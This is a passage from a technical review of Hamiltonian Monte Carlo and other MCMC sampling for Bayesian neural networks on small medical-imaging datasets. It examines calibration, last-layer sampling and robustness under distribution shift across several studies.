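For dropout against ensembles on the synthetic data with 50 examples, $\sigma_{\text{pred}}$ is about 0.025, so the MDD is $0.84 \times 0.025 = 0.021$. The estimated difference is only 0.015, or 0.6 times $\sigma_{\text{pred}}$. A standard normal variable exceeds $-0.6$ with a probability of about 73%, close to the 72% in the paper. Dropout is almost certainly better on average, yet more than a quarter of single experiments would favour ensembles. It took 200 training examples for 80% of experiments to rank the two methods correctly. The 80% criterion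 is lenient, since a coin toss gives the right order half the time and the criterion doesn't require statistical significance.

The study used small training sets and measured calibration through coverage, but it had no medical images and no classification task. Its networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 64 units, so its sample sizes don't carry over to convolutional networks trained on scans. Zhan and colleagues used MCMC to fit the hierarchical model of the scores, but none of the six methods used it to sample a network's weights. The networks had about 5,000 weights and at most 500 training examples, so HMC would be a realistic seventh method.

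## Chest X-rays and breast histology: accuracy without a calibration test

Unlike Zhan and colleagues, Sun applies an MCMC-sampled Bayesian network to medical images, in *Optimizing MCMC-Driven Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Precision Medical Image Classification* (2024). Sun finds this network 7 percentage points more accurate than a convolutional network on both chest X-rays and breast tissue slides. The paper does not measure calibration, so these results don't show whether the predicted probabilities are more trustworthy.

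### Sun's model and its accuracy

A convolutional network first turns each image into a feature vector, a list of numbers (256 in Sun's example) that summarises the patterns in the image. A Bayesian network then takes this vector as input and returns class probabilities. Sun describes sampling the Bayesian network's weights by Metropolis-Hastings and adds HMC for efficiency. The paper doesn't give the prior, the length of the chain or the number of draws averaged.

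| Method | Chest X-rays | Breast histology |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 72% | 77% |
| Support vector machine | 75% | 79% |
| Convolutional network | 78% | 81% |
| Bayesian network sampled by MCMC | 85% | 88% |

Sun reports accuracy, precision, recall, F1 scores and, for the breast images, a ROC curve, which depends only on how the network ranks the cases. None of these metrics measures calibration. The paper does not report ECE, NLL, a Brier score or a reliability diagram, although all of them can be calculated from the model's predicted probabilities. Sun describes the model as more robust but includes no out-of-distribution test.

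The datasets are also larger than the paper's title suggests. They hold 5,856 X-rays and 7,909 breast images, so an 80% training share would be about 4,700 and 6,300. Sun didn't repeat the comparison on smaller subsets, so the results don't show whether the advantage grows or disappears with 300 images.

It is also unclear whether the X-ray accuracy is for two classes or three. Sun lists two classes for the dataset, but the confusion matrix has three: normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. Most of the difficulty is in telling the two pneumonias apart, and merging them into one class would remove those errors.

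### What a 7-point gap is worth

Sun does not state how many images were in the test sets. If each network had its own test set of $n$ independent images, the standard error of the difference on the X-rays would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{n} + \frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{n}}$$

With 100 test images, the standard error is 5.5 points, so the gap is about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. With 600 images, the standard error is 2.2 points and the gap is about 3.1 standard errors. With a fifth of the X-rays, or about 1,170 images, the gap would be 4.4 standard errors. Testing both networks on the same images would usually make the comparison more precise, but including several images from one patient would make it less so. Sun doesn't say whether the split kept patients together.

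If the test sets were that large, the gap is unlikely to be due to which images happened to be in them. Random variation in training is harder to rule out, because Sun reports only one accuracy for each method and no repeated runs. Sun also reports no chain diagnostics, so we can't tell whether the draws resemble the posterior.

Even a repeatable gap might not come from MCMC. Sun combines the sampling with data augmentation (rotated, flipped and rescaled copies of the training images), dropout and weight decay, and doesn't say whether the convolutional network was trained with them too. A fairer baseline would be a point-estimate classifier trained on the same feature vectors and augmented images. Adding a deep ensemble to the comparison would show whether any remaining gain required MCMC or only averaging the predictions of several networks.

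Augmentation can also distort the posterior. A likelihood with one factor per copy counts a rotated scan as if it came from a new patient. In the earlier example, giving every correct label a 1% higher probability made one set of weights 2.7 times as probable as another after 100 images. With four versions of each image, the ratio becomes $1.01^{400} \approx 54$. The posterior is then much narrower than 100 scans justify, which tends to make the averaged predictions overconfident. Sun trains on the augmented images but does not explain how they enter the likelihood.

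### Sampling only the head

Sun's design is a version of a common shortcut, which is to train most of the network in the usual way and sample only its last layer, or a small network (the "head") on top of the features. Write $\phi(x)$ for the feature vector of image $x$ and $W$ for the weights of the head. The chain draws $W$ from

$$p(W \mid D, \phi) \propto p(W)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid \phi(x_i), W)$$

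while $\phi$ stays fixed. This captures uncertainty about how to combine the features into a diagnosis, but not uncertainty about the features themselves. Let $q$ be the probability of malignancy that one draw gives a particular scan. If both parts of the network could vary, the variance of $q$ would split into two terms:

$$\text{Var}(q) = E_\phi\bigl[\text{Var}(q \mid \phi)\bigr] + \text{Var}_\phi\bigl(E[q \mid \phi]\bigr)$$

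Sampling the head estimates the variance inside the first term, for a single $\phi$, and leaves out the second term entirely.

Suppose three draws of the head, all using one set of features, give probabilities of 90%, 94% and 98% for a scan. Three draws using another set of features, which fits the training scans equally well, would give 40%, 50% and 60%. A clinic that sampled the head only on the first set would see an average of 94% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Across both sets, the average is 72% and the standard deviation is 23 points.

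More draws can't fix this, because if an unfamiliar image produces the same feature vector as a typical benign scan, every draw of the head gives both images the same probability. Training the features and the head on the same small dataset adds another risk. A network that has memorised 300 scans can produce features that separate the classes almost perfectly, and the head's posterior is then computed as if that separation were genuine evidence. Features trained on other images avoid using the same data twice, but they may suit medical scans less well.

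The method is attractive because it needs little computation. Vellenga, Steinhauer and colleagues applied it to a video network with about 94 million weights in *Last Layer Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2025). Computing the features of one short video took about 361 billion arithmetic operations, while each extra draw of a five-class last layer took 7,680. Fifty draws therefore add about a millionth to the computation for a prediction, whereas an ensemble of five full networks multiplies it by five. Sampling also needs little computation, because the computer can calculate the training features once and store them.

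Researchers disagree about how much the missing term matters. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) says that last-layer methods ignore epistemic uncertainty in the features. It cites an experiment by Brosse and colleagues in which last-layer dropout gave only part of the benefit of full dropout or a deep ensemble. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work as evidence that a last-layer approach performs comparably to a full Bayesian network.

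Wilson and colleagues then compared two versions of a linear approximation around each network's trained weights, one letting all the weights vary and the other only those in the last layer. On nine regression datasets the two versions had similar ECE and NLL, and the last-layer version was sometimes better. On image classification, neither was consistently better at flagging wrong predictions or unfamiliar images. In their theory, the last-layer version is worse only when training examples far outnumber the units in the network's layers, the opposite of a clinic with 300 scans and 2,048 features. In their experiments, that disadvantage disappeared after training.

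This is good evidence that last-layer uncertainty need not be worse, but it does not settle the question for MCMC. Both versions start from one trained network, so unlike deep ensembles, they cannot represent what a differently trained network would have learned. Deep ensembles performed best in the image tests that included them.

Vellenga and colleagues compared last-layer HMC with full HMC more directly, though only on toy problems. In a two-class problem, full HMC's uncertainty away from the data kept growing as the number of draws rose to 100, while last-layer HMC stopped improving after 50. In a regression problem with a gap between two groups of points, uncertainty rose inside the gap with full HMC but hardly at all with last-layer HMC or a deep ensemble. Sampling only the last layer may therefore worsen uncertainty estimates more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

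### Last-layer HMC with calibration measured

The clearest improvement in calibration comes from drug discovery, not imaging. In *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, Friesacher, Engkvist and colleagues (2025) used lists of chemical substructures to predict whether compounds are active against three proteins: CYP3A4 (7,619 measurements), MAO-A (2,917) and hERG (9,558). They used three fifths of the data for training and kept similar compounds in the same subset, much as a medical study should keep each patient's images together.

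The baseline was a small two-layer network. Friesacher and colleagues replaced its last layer with a Bayesian logistic regression, which they sampled with one HMC chain. They discarded 500 draws and kept 1,000. Each draw took 1,200 gradient steps, so the whole chain took 1.8 million. That is practical for a logistic regression but would require a great deal of compute for a large network.

They also tested Platt scaling, which corrects a trained network's outputs on held-out data much as temperature scaling does, but fits a shift as well as a scale. The preprint of the study, *Achieving Well-Informed Decision-Making in Drug Discovery* (2024), gives these average ECEs:

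| Method | CYP3A4 | MAO-A | hERG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 0.070 | 0.170 | 0.029 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.029 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.082 |
| Platt scaling | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.015 |
| Last layer sampled by HMC | 0.059 | 0.047 | 0.011 |

On MAO-A, the smallest dataset, HMC cut the ECE by almost three quarters and the Brier score from 0.212 to 0.185. The area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking, barely changed (0.722 to 0.725), so the gain was in calibration. On hERG, HMC had a significantly lower calibration error than every other method. The CYP3A4 result is weaker. The published article reports a significant improvement, but in the preprint HMC's ECE had a standard deviation of 0.033 across ten runs and its Brier score was slightly worse than the baseline's.

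It is unclear how much of this is due to averaging over the posterior. Friesacher and colleagues chose the width of the prior on a validation set, and they suggest that this tuning may itself improve calibration. They did not test a single logistic regression with the same tuned prior, which would have separated the effect of the prior from that of the sampling. Platt scaling also uses the validation set, and it did about as well on MAO-A and better on CYP3A4 without any Markov chain. The deep ensemble's failure may also be specific to this setting. Friesacher and colleagues suspect that their small, carefully tuned networks were not overconfident enough to benefit from it, and they caution that the findings may not carry over to larger networks.

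The results on images are less encouraging. Vellenga and colleagues used last-layer HMC to recognise drivers' actions and intentions in three video datasets, two of them with fewer than 600 videos. They measured calibration with the adaptive calibration error, which uses equal-mass bins and averages over the classes, so the values are not comparable with the ECEs above. The results below use one sampler setting per dataset and are averaged over five random seeds. Each cell gives accuracy, then calibration error.

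| Dataset | Videos | Single network | Ensemble of 5 | Last-layer HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 2,898 | 87.2%, 0.027 | 89.7%, 0.019 | 88.4%, 0.028 |
| Brain4Cars | 594 | 92.3%, 0.050 | 90.9%, 0.059 | 90.3%, 0.027 |
| ROAD | 341 | 71.6%, 0.063 | 74.2%, 0.066 | 61.8%, 0.083 |

HMC nearly halved the calibration error on Brain4Cars but reduced accuracy somewhat. On ROAD, the smallest dataset, both calibration and accuracy were worse. The single network and the ensemble were each evaluated only once, and the differences are noisy with so few videos, but there is no sign that the benefit is larger on smaller datasets.

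Choosing the best settings separately for each seed made the method look much better, especially on unfamiliar videos. When Vellenga and colleagues removed the rarest manoeuvre in AIDE from training, the sampled network ranked a video of that manoeuvre as more uncertain than a familiar one 91% of the time. With the same settings for all seeds, this fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The chains were also short, with at most 50 draws. The $\hat{R}$ values were mostly below 1.1, but most weights had a low effective sample size.

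### A brain-tumour classifier trained on 53 patients

Work of this kind on medical data is scarce. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of a neighbouring field, describes MCMC as ideal for biosignals because the networks and datasets are usually small, but it found only one study that had implemented it. That study used a form of SGHMC to classify imagined movements. The sampler did better than an ensemble when both used one network design, and there was no significant difference when they used another.

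In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Classification of Adamantinomatous Craniopharyngioma from Preoperative MRI*, Prince, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) sampled last-layer weights with a very small MRI training set. To distinguish one type of brain tumour from others in the same region, they used scans from 53 patients for training and a reported 33 for testing. A network trained on ordinary photographs turned each scan into 2,048 features, and only a small classifier on top learned from the scans.

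Prince and colleagues trained two versions of the last layer and joined them by a curve through a low-dimensional space of weights. They then drew 5,000 sets of weights from the curve using elliptical slice sampling, an MCMC method for models with Gaussian priors. Restricting sampling to this curve makes it easier but excludes any plausible weights elsewhere.

Choosing the class with the higher average probability gave 68.6% accuracy. Prince and colleagues call the sampled classifier "calibrated" and take its lower performance as a sign that their earlier model was overfitted. But they report no ECE, NLL or Brier score, and lower accuracy is not evidence of better calibration. The average probabilities for the two classes were also nearly equal for almost all patients, so they gave little indication of which cases were doubtful.

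The spread of the draws was more informative. It tended to be wider for patients with the target tumour, and Prince and colleagues built a second classifier from this pattern. The system accepted the first classifier's diagnosis only when the second agreed, and otherwise abstained. It abstained on 12 patients, about a third, and reached 95.5% accuracy on the rest. The abstract describes this as an improvement from 80.8%, but in the body of the paper 0.808 is the earlier model's area under the precision-recall curve, not its accuracy.

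The 95.5% is probably too optimistic, because Prince and colleagues found the pattern and evaluated the rule on the same test patients. The percentages fit 35 test cases better than the stated 33, because 24 correct out of 35 is 68.6% and no whole number out of 33 gives that figure. Testing the rule on new patients would show whether the spread of the draws identifies doubtful cases, and the same data could be used to calculate the missing Brier score.

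## Full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on standard image benchmarks

Prince and colleagues sampled only the last layer of their tumour classifier, so we can learn little from their results about the posterior over all the weights of an image network. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues sampled every weight of a 20-layer network using full-batch HMC, which computes each gradient on the whole training set. They measured calibration, but on everyday photographs rather than medical images, and they trained on 40,960 images, far more than most clinics have. Their experiment is now a reference for methods that need less computation, and a later competition scored its entries against HMC samples.

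### How HMC makes a proposal

HMC replaces the random step of basic Metropolis-Hastings with a long simulated movement that follows the shape of the posterior. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares it to a frictionless puck sliding over a surface of varying height. The puck's position is the current set of weights $w$, and the height of the surface is the potential energy

$$U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$$

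Probable weights therefore lie in the valleys. The puck also has a momentum $v$, with one component per weight, and a kinetic energy $K(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2$. The momentum serves only to move the puck across the surface and doesn't correspond to anything in the network. The puck slows as it climbs and speeds up as it descends, while the total energy $H(w,v) = U(w) + K(v)$ stays constant.

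One iteration of HMC runs as follows:

1. Draw a new momentum $v$, each component from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Simulate the movement with $L$ "leapfrog" steps of size $\varepsilon$. Each step updates half the momentum, then the weights, then the other half of the momentum:

$$v \leftarrow v - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \varepsilon v, \qquad v \leftarrow v - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$$

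3. Accept the end point $(w', v')$ with probability $\min\bigl(1,\ \exp(H(w,v) - H(w',v'))\bigr)$. Otherwise stay at $w$ and record it again.

With an exact simulation, the energy would stay constant and HMC would accept every proposal, however distant. Finite steps introduce a small energy error, which the acceptance test corrects. The test needs no other correction because leapfrog steps are exactly reversible and preserve volume, meaning that they map a region of starting points to a region of the same size. Cruder schemes, such as Euler's method, don't preserve volume. Neal shows that Euler's method, which updates the weights and momentum together from their old values, spirals off to infinity even on a one-dimensional Gaussian. Leapfrog errors usually stay bounded as the number of steps grows, according to *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (2011), so HMC can still accept the end of a very long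 trajectory.

The earlier one-weight model, with three malignant scans and one benign, is small enough to follow by hand. The slope of its potential energy is $4\sigma(w) - 3 + w$. Start at $w = 0$, suppose the momentum draw is $v = 1$, and take three steps of size 0.5 (values rounded):

| Steps taken | $w$ | $v$ | Potential energy | Kinetic energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.77 | 0.50 | 3.27 |
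| 1 | 0.63 | 1.19 | 2.54 | 0.71 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 0.82 | 2.96 | 0.34 | 3.30 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.00 | 3.34 |

The total energy has risen by 0.066, so HMC accepts the move to $w = 1.44$ with probability $e^{-0.066}$, or 94%. Six steps of size 0.25 cover the same simulated time with an energy error of 0.015 and an acceptance probability of almost 99%, but they need twice as many gradient evaluations.

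The user has to choose both the step size and the trajectory length $\tau = L\varepsilon$. Short trajectories produce samples that resemble each other. Long ones need more gradients, and so do small steps. If the posterior were a Gaussian with the same standard deviation $\alpha$ in every direction, a trajectory of length $\pi\alpha/2$ would exchange the roles of position and momentum, and the new weights would be independent of the old ones. Izmailov and colleagues used this length with the standard deviation of the prior, after finding that the posterior spread of most weights was close to the prior's. Their prior variance was 0.2 and their step size was $10^{-5}$, so each sample took

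$$L = \frac{\pi\sqrt{0.2}/2}{10^{-5}} \approx 70{,}248 \text{ steps}$$

Larger steps would have required less computation but been less accurate. In a short test, the average acceptance probability fell from 72% at a step size of $10^{-5}$ to 22% at $10^{-4}$.

### Why each step needs every image

Ordinary training computes each gradient from a mini-batch, which held 80 images for the point-estimate networks in this experiment. In HMC, a mini-batch gradient belongs to a different energy surface from the full dataset's. Smaller steps don't help, because they only make the trajectory follow the wrong surface more accurately. Betancourt (2015), in *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling*, demonstrates the problem by estimating the mean of 500 numbers with a standard deviation of 2. The posterior for that mean has a standard deviation of about 0.09. A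 trajectory computed from ten of the numbers circles a centre that is typically about 0.62, or seven posterior standard deviations, from the right one. With half the data, the typical error is still one posterior standard deviation.

Drawing a new mini-batch at every step lets some of the errors cancel. Betancourt shows that they cancel completely only if each trajectory uses every batch equally often, which removes the computational saving from using mini-batches. An acceptance test on the full data would correct the remaining error, but in high dimensions it would reject nearly every proposal. Without the test, the samples are biased. SGHMC is faster but has some bias, and it uses friction to limit the effect of the gradient noise.

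One way to use subsets correctly is to sample them along with the parameters, as in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Energy Conserving Subsampling* (2017). The method alternates between updating the subset and updating the parameters, and it uses the current subset for both the energy and the acceptance test in the parameter update.

A clinic with only 300 scans can compute full gradients, so the rule against random augmentation may matter more there. If every evaluation of $U(w)$ uses newly rotated or flipped images, the function keeps changing and there is no fixed energy to conserve. Averaging over the random changes doesn't solve the problem, because the averaged loss no longer corresponds to a proper likelihood. A fixed set of augmented copies would keep the function fixed, but it would count each scan several times, as discussed for Sun's classifier.

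Izmailov and colleagues therefore trained every method without augmentation. This makes the comparison fair, but the point-estimate network is weaker than one a clinic would normally use. They also replaced batch normalization, because this common layer makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, so the likelihood no longer has a separate factor for each image.

### Sixty million passes through the training set

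The main experiment trained a ResNet-20 network on CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains on 512 TPU devices, Google's chips for neural networks. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept the next 240, for a total of 720. Each sample took about an hour and required 70,248 gradients, each computed over the full training set. Including the discarded samples, the 870 iterations took about 61 million passes through the training set. Training a point-estimate network took 500 passes, and training a deep ensemble of 50 networks took 25,000.

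The same number of gradients on 300 images would take less than a hundredth of the computation if the images were 32 × 32 pixels, like CIFAR's. Scans of 224 × 224 pixels have 49 times as many pixels each, so the full run would still take about a third of the computation.

The chains' predictions agreed well but not perfectly. The $\hat{R}$ values given earlier were below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but very large for some weights. In a more direct check of convergence, one chain was compared with the other two combined. They predicted the same class for 94% of the test images, and their predicted probabilities differed by an average of 7.4 percentage points in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences over the classes). Performance rose slowly over the first 50 or so iterations before levelling off, so Izmailov and colleagues discarded the samples from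 those iterations.

*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) also reports better mixing in the outputs than in the weights, on regression problems with 100 to 500 examples. Adjustments that improved the weight diagnostics did not appreciably change the predictions.

Still, the classical $\hat{R}$ used here can miss a drift that all the chains share. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) gives an example in which splitting each chain in half raises the statistic from 1.00 to 1.56. Matsui Smola (2026) proves in *MCMC Can See Can't See* that no finite list of diagnostics can certify convergence. In one demonstration, four chains started in the same half of a two-peaked distribution and never left it in any of 30 repetitions, yet $\hat{R}$ never exceeded 1.0023. Izmailov and colleagues started their chains from different random weights, which makes this failure less likely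 but cannot rule it out.

### Accuracy, calibration and unfamiliar images

Izmailov and colleagues report the following averages over three runs. Agreement is the share of clean test images for which a method chose the same class as HMC. For HMC, agreement is between one chain and the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
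| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| Point-estimate network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 78.2% | 92.0% |
| SGHMC, cyclical step size | 89.6% | 76.4% | 92.7% |

On clean images, HMC was 6 points more accurate than the point-estimate network and about 1 point more accurate than the deep ensemble. In the main comparison, it also had the best log-likelihood on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

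HMC did less well on calibration. The point-estimate network had the worst ECE on both datasets, and the other methods were close together, though variational inference was particularly well calibrated on CIFAR-100. The calibration curves for CIFAR-10 show that the point-estimate network was very overconfident and all the other methods were somewhat underconfident, with deep ensembles and variational inference closest to the diagonal. HMC's advantage over the ensemble in log-likelihood therefore probably came from greater accuracy and a better separation of easy and hard images. The comparison did not include a temperature-scaled network, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement over the point-estimate network could have been achieved by fitting a single parameter.

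Izmailov and colleagues also ran HMC on five tabular regression datasets, which were closer in size to clinical data. Four of them had only 277 to 927 training examples, and three (Concrete, Yacht and Energy) also appear in the study by Zhan and colleagues. Over 20 random splits, HMC generally matched or beat the other methods on error and log-likelihood. Each HMC run used a network with 50 hidden units and a single GPU. These results are encouraging for small datasets, but the comparison did not include a deep ensemble or a separate measure of calibration.

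To test out-of-distribution detection, Izmailov and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 and checked whether they were less confident on images from CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a model is less confident on a randomly chosen image from one of these other datasets than on a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
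|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC did slightly better than the ensemble, but the gap on CIFAR-100 is too small to matter in practice, and the values have no error bars. Two specialised detectors, ODIN and the Mahalanobis method, did far better on SVHN, so a clinic that mainly wants to catch unsuitable images has better options than HMC.

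### Corrupted images

The corrupted images in the first of these tables come from CIFAR-10-C, which adds corruptions such as noise, blur and pixelation to the test photographs at five intensities. HMC had the lowest average accuracy, although it practically tied with the point-estimate network. Its accuracy also fell the most from clean to corrupted images, by 19 points compared with 12 for the point-estimate network. At the strongest pixelation, where a person could still recognise the images, HMC reached 44% accuracy and the point-estimate network 69%.

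A faulty sampler is unlikely to explain HMC's weakness on corrupted images. SGHMC with a cyclical step size agreed with HMC more often than plain SGHMC did, and it was less accurate on those images. Closer approximations to the posterior therefore seem to do worse on corrupted images.

Lower accuracy would be less of a problem if confidence fell with it, since a clinic could refer the doubtful cases. The evidence that it does is mixed. For ResNet-20, HMC's ECE was better than the point-estimate network's under some corruptions and worse under others. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with a smaller convolutional network in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. On average, HMC had a better ECE and log-likelihood than the point-estimate network. But under heavy corruption it was much worse than a deep ensemble on both, and under the strongest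 pixelation and impulse noise it was worse than even the point-estimate network.

### Weights that the training data leave free

Under covariate shift, the test images have a different distribution from the training images, but the relation between image and label stays the same. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues attribute much of HMC's weakness under such shifts to weights that do not affect the network's predictions on the training images.

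The simplest case is a pixel that is always black. A unit in a fully connected first layer computes

$$z = \phi\Bigl(\sum_i x_i w_i + b\Bigr)$$

where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $b$ is a bias and $\phi$ is the activation function. If pixel $k$ is zero in every training image, the product $x_k w_k$ is always zero and the likelihood does not depend on $w_k$. With a prior that treats $w_k$ as independent of the other weights $w_{-k}$, the posterior splits into two factors:

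$$p(w \mid D) = p(w_{-k} \mid D)\; p(w_k)$$

The posterior of $w_k$ is therefore the same as its prior, and every HMC sample contains a random value for it. MAP training maximises the same product, so it sets $w_k$ to the prior's most probable value, which is zero for a centred Gaussian. Weight decay pushes it there during training.

The difference is invisible until the pixel lights up. Suppose 100 such pixels take the value 0.5 in a test image and the prior variance is 0.2, as in the CIFAR experiment. The sum $\sum 0.5\,w_k$ then adds noise to the unit's input with a standard deviation of

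$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.5^2 \times 0.2} = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$$

With the prior variance of 0.01 that Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used for handwritten digits, the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.5, whereas the MAP network adds none.

Each unit in the layer receives its own noise, and each HMC sample has a different set of random weights. The noise averages to zero over the samples, but its effect on the predictions does not, because the later layers are nonlinear. If the pixels become bright enough, the class that each sampled network predicts depends almost entirely on its random weights. In Bayesian linear regression, the same free weights widen the uncertainty but leave the average prediction unchanged. A sampled last layer with a single set of weights, like the one in the drug-discovery study, is close to linear regression and should be less affected.

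The same thing happens with any weighted sum of pixels that is constant across the training set, not only with black pixels, because the data don't constrain the matching combination of weights. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST by measuring the HMC weights along the directions in which the training images hardly vary. The spread of these weights almost exactly matched the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise to the images along those directions reduced HMC's accuracy but barely affected MAP's.

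This also explains why several methods that need less compute are more robust. A deep ensemble averages networks that each have near-zero values for the free weights, and Monte Carlo dropout starts from one such network. Variational inference with independent Gaussians can't represent most of the free combinations, although it can still have the problem with single black pixels. On digits with Gaussian noise, MAP was 71% accurate, variational inference 63% and HMC 43%.

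### Very small training sets

A small training set leaves many weights unconstrained, even if the test images come from the same scanner. In a set of 300 scans of 64 × 64 pixels, each scan has 4,096 pixel values, but the scans can differ from one another in at most 299 independent directions. In a fully connected first layer, at least 3,797 combinations of each unit's weights would therefore keep their prior distribution. New scans would vary in some of the remaining directions, where these weights would add random noise.

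Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this with a fully connected network on subsets of MNIST, and measured accuracy:

| Training images | MAP | HMC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

With 50 MNIST training images, which leave at least 735 of the 784 pixel directions unconstrained, HMC was 13 points less accurate than MAP. The gap disappeared with 1,000 images, so Bayesian averaging does not necessarily help most when data are scarcest. The test did not measure calibration, and the HMC network's probabilities could still have been better calibrated despite its lower accuracy. Each training size was also tested on only one subset, so chance could have affected the results, though 13 points would be a large gap to attribute to an unlucky draw.

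Convolutional networks should be less vulnerable, at least in their first layer. A convolutional filter applies the same few weights to every small patch of the image, so how well the data constrain those weights depends on how the patches vary. The same 300 scans contain about 1.2 million patches of 5 × 5 pixels, enough to constrain 25 weights unless the patches have a fixed structure. Weights in later layers can still be unconstrained, for instance if a hidden unit outputs zero for every training image.

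### Black borders in medical scans

Many medical images have a border that never changes, such as the air around a head in an MRI scan or the dark frame around an endoscopy image. If another hospital crops its images differently or prints a label in the corner, pixels that were always black during training can become bright. A fully connected Bayesian network would then add random noise of the kind calculated above. A border with a constant nonzero value after normalization would cause the same problem, because the bias can cancel its effect during training. These effects are inferred from the theory, since the experiments used digits and photographs.

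For convolutional networks, the border is probably a minor risk, because the filter weights that process it also process the interior of the scan. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues make the same point about black pixels in general. A change in image texture seems more dangerous. Neighbouring pixels in a smooth scan have nearly equal values, so the differences between them hardly vary and the data barely constrain some combinations of filter weights. A noisier scanner would make those differences large. Consistent with this, Gaussian noise did great harm to the convolutional HMC network on MNIST, while shifting the digits sideways, which leaves the patches unchanged, did little.

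Moving a network between hospitals may also resemble moving it between photo collections. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on STL-10, another set of photographs with nine of the same classes, HMC was much less accurate than a deep ensemble but more accurate than MAP, so HMC does not do worse than a single network under every shift.

### Priors that restrain the free weights

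The derivation suggests a remedy, which is to give the free combinations of weights a prior with very little variance. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues call their version the EmpCov prior. For the first layer, it is

$$p(w^{1}) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training images, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In a direction where the images never vary, $\Sigma$ contributes nothing and the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. HMC then samples values near zero, much as MAP would choose. For convolutional layers, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the patches. The prior uses the images but not their labels.

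EmpCov raised the accuracy of a convolutional HMC network on MNIST digits with Gaussian noise from 33% to 58%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched deep ensembles on log-likelihood and ECE, which makes it the remedy most relevant to calibration. However, HMC with EmpCov was still less accurate than MAP on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

EmpCov also did little for MNIST digits with altered brightness or added fog. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel shifts a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of its weights, and EmpCov does not restrict that sum enough. A second prior, SumFilter, pulls the sum towards zero, which greatly improved accuracy under brightness and fog but did not help with Gaussian noise. A hospital would therefore need to know whether to expect, for example, a change in exposure or a noisier detector. Lowering the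 posterior temperature, a disputed practice, also helped with noise but not much with other corruptions.

Neither prior protects against misleading cues like a ruler beside a mole. In one test, ten pixels in the training digits encoded the correct class, but the test digits lacked this cue. With a fully connected network, EmpCov lowered HMC's accuracy from 91% to 87% and worsened its log-likelihood. The cue was a major source of variation in the training images, so EmpCov let the corresponding weights vary more.

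The later paper *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a prior that depends on both the training inputs and the test input, and simulates future shifts by training on different subsets of the data. It approximates the posterior by variational inference, so it doesn't show how HMC would perform with this prior. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) compares nine approximate and averaging methods on sleep recordings. According to the paper, it is unsettled whether approximate Bayesian averaging reliably helps under distribution shift. The paper cites work in which a more detailed posterior around each member of a deep ensemble improved results on unfamiliar data but worsened them on familiar data.

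## Cardiac MRI segmentation trained on 80 patients

Few studies combine some form of MCMC with medical images, a small training set and a calibration test. Zhao, Tourais and colleagues (2024) did so in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, training on heart scans from 80 patients and measuring calibration with ECE, NLL and the Brier score. Full-batch HMC needs a great deal of computation and rules out random data augmentation, which most medical networks depend on. Zhao and colleagues instead sampled the weights by stochastic gradient HMC (SGHMC), an approximate method that takes no longer than training one network and can be combined with augmentation. The averaged predictions were much better calibrated than those of a single network. However, most of the gain remained when they switched off the sampler's added noise, which distinguishes SGHMC from ordinary training.

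### The task and the patients

In segmentation, the network labels every voxel (a 3D pixel) instead of the scan as a whole. One patient therefore supplies many thousands of labels, although neighbouring voxels are far from independent. Here each voxel was labelled as left ventricle, heart muscle, right ventricle or background. The network was nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system that configures itself for each dataset.

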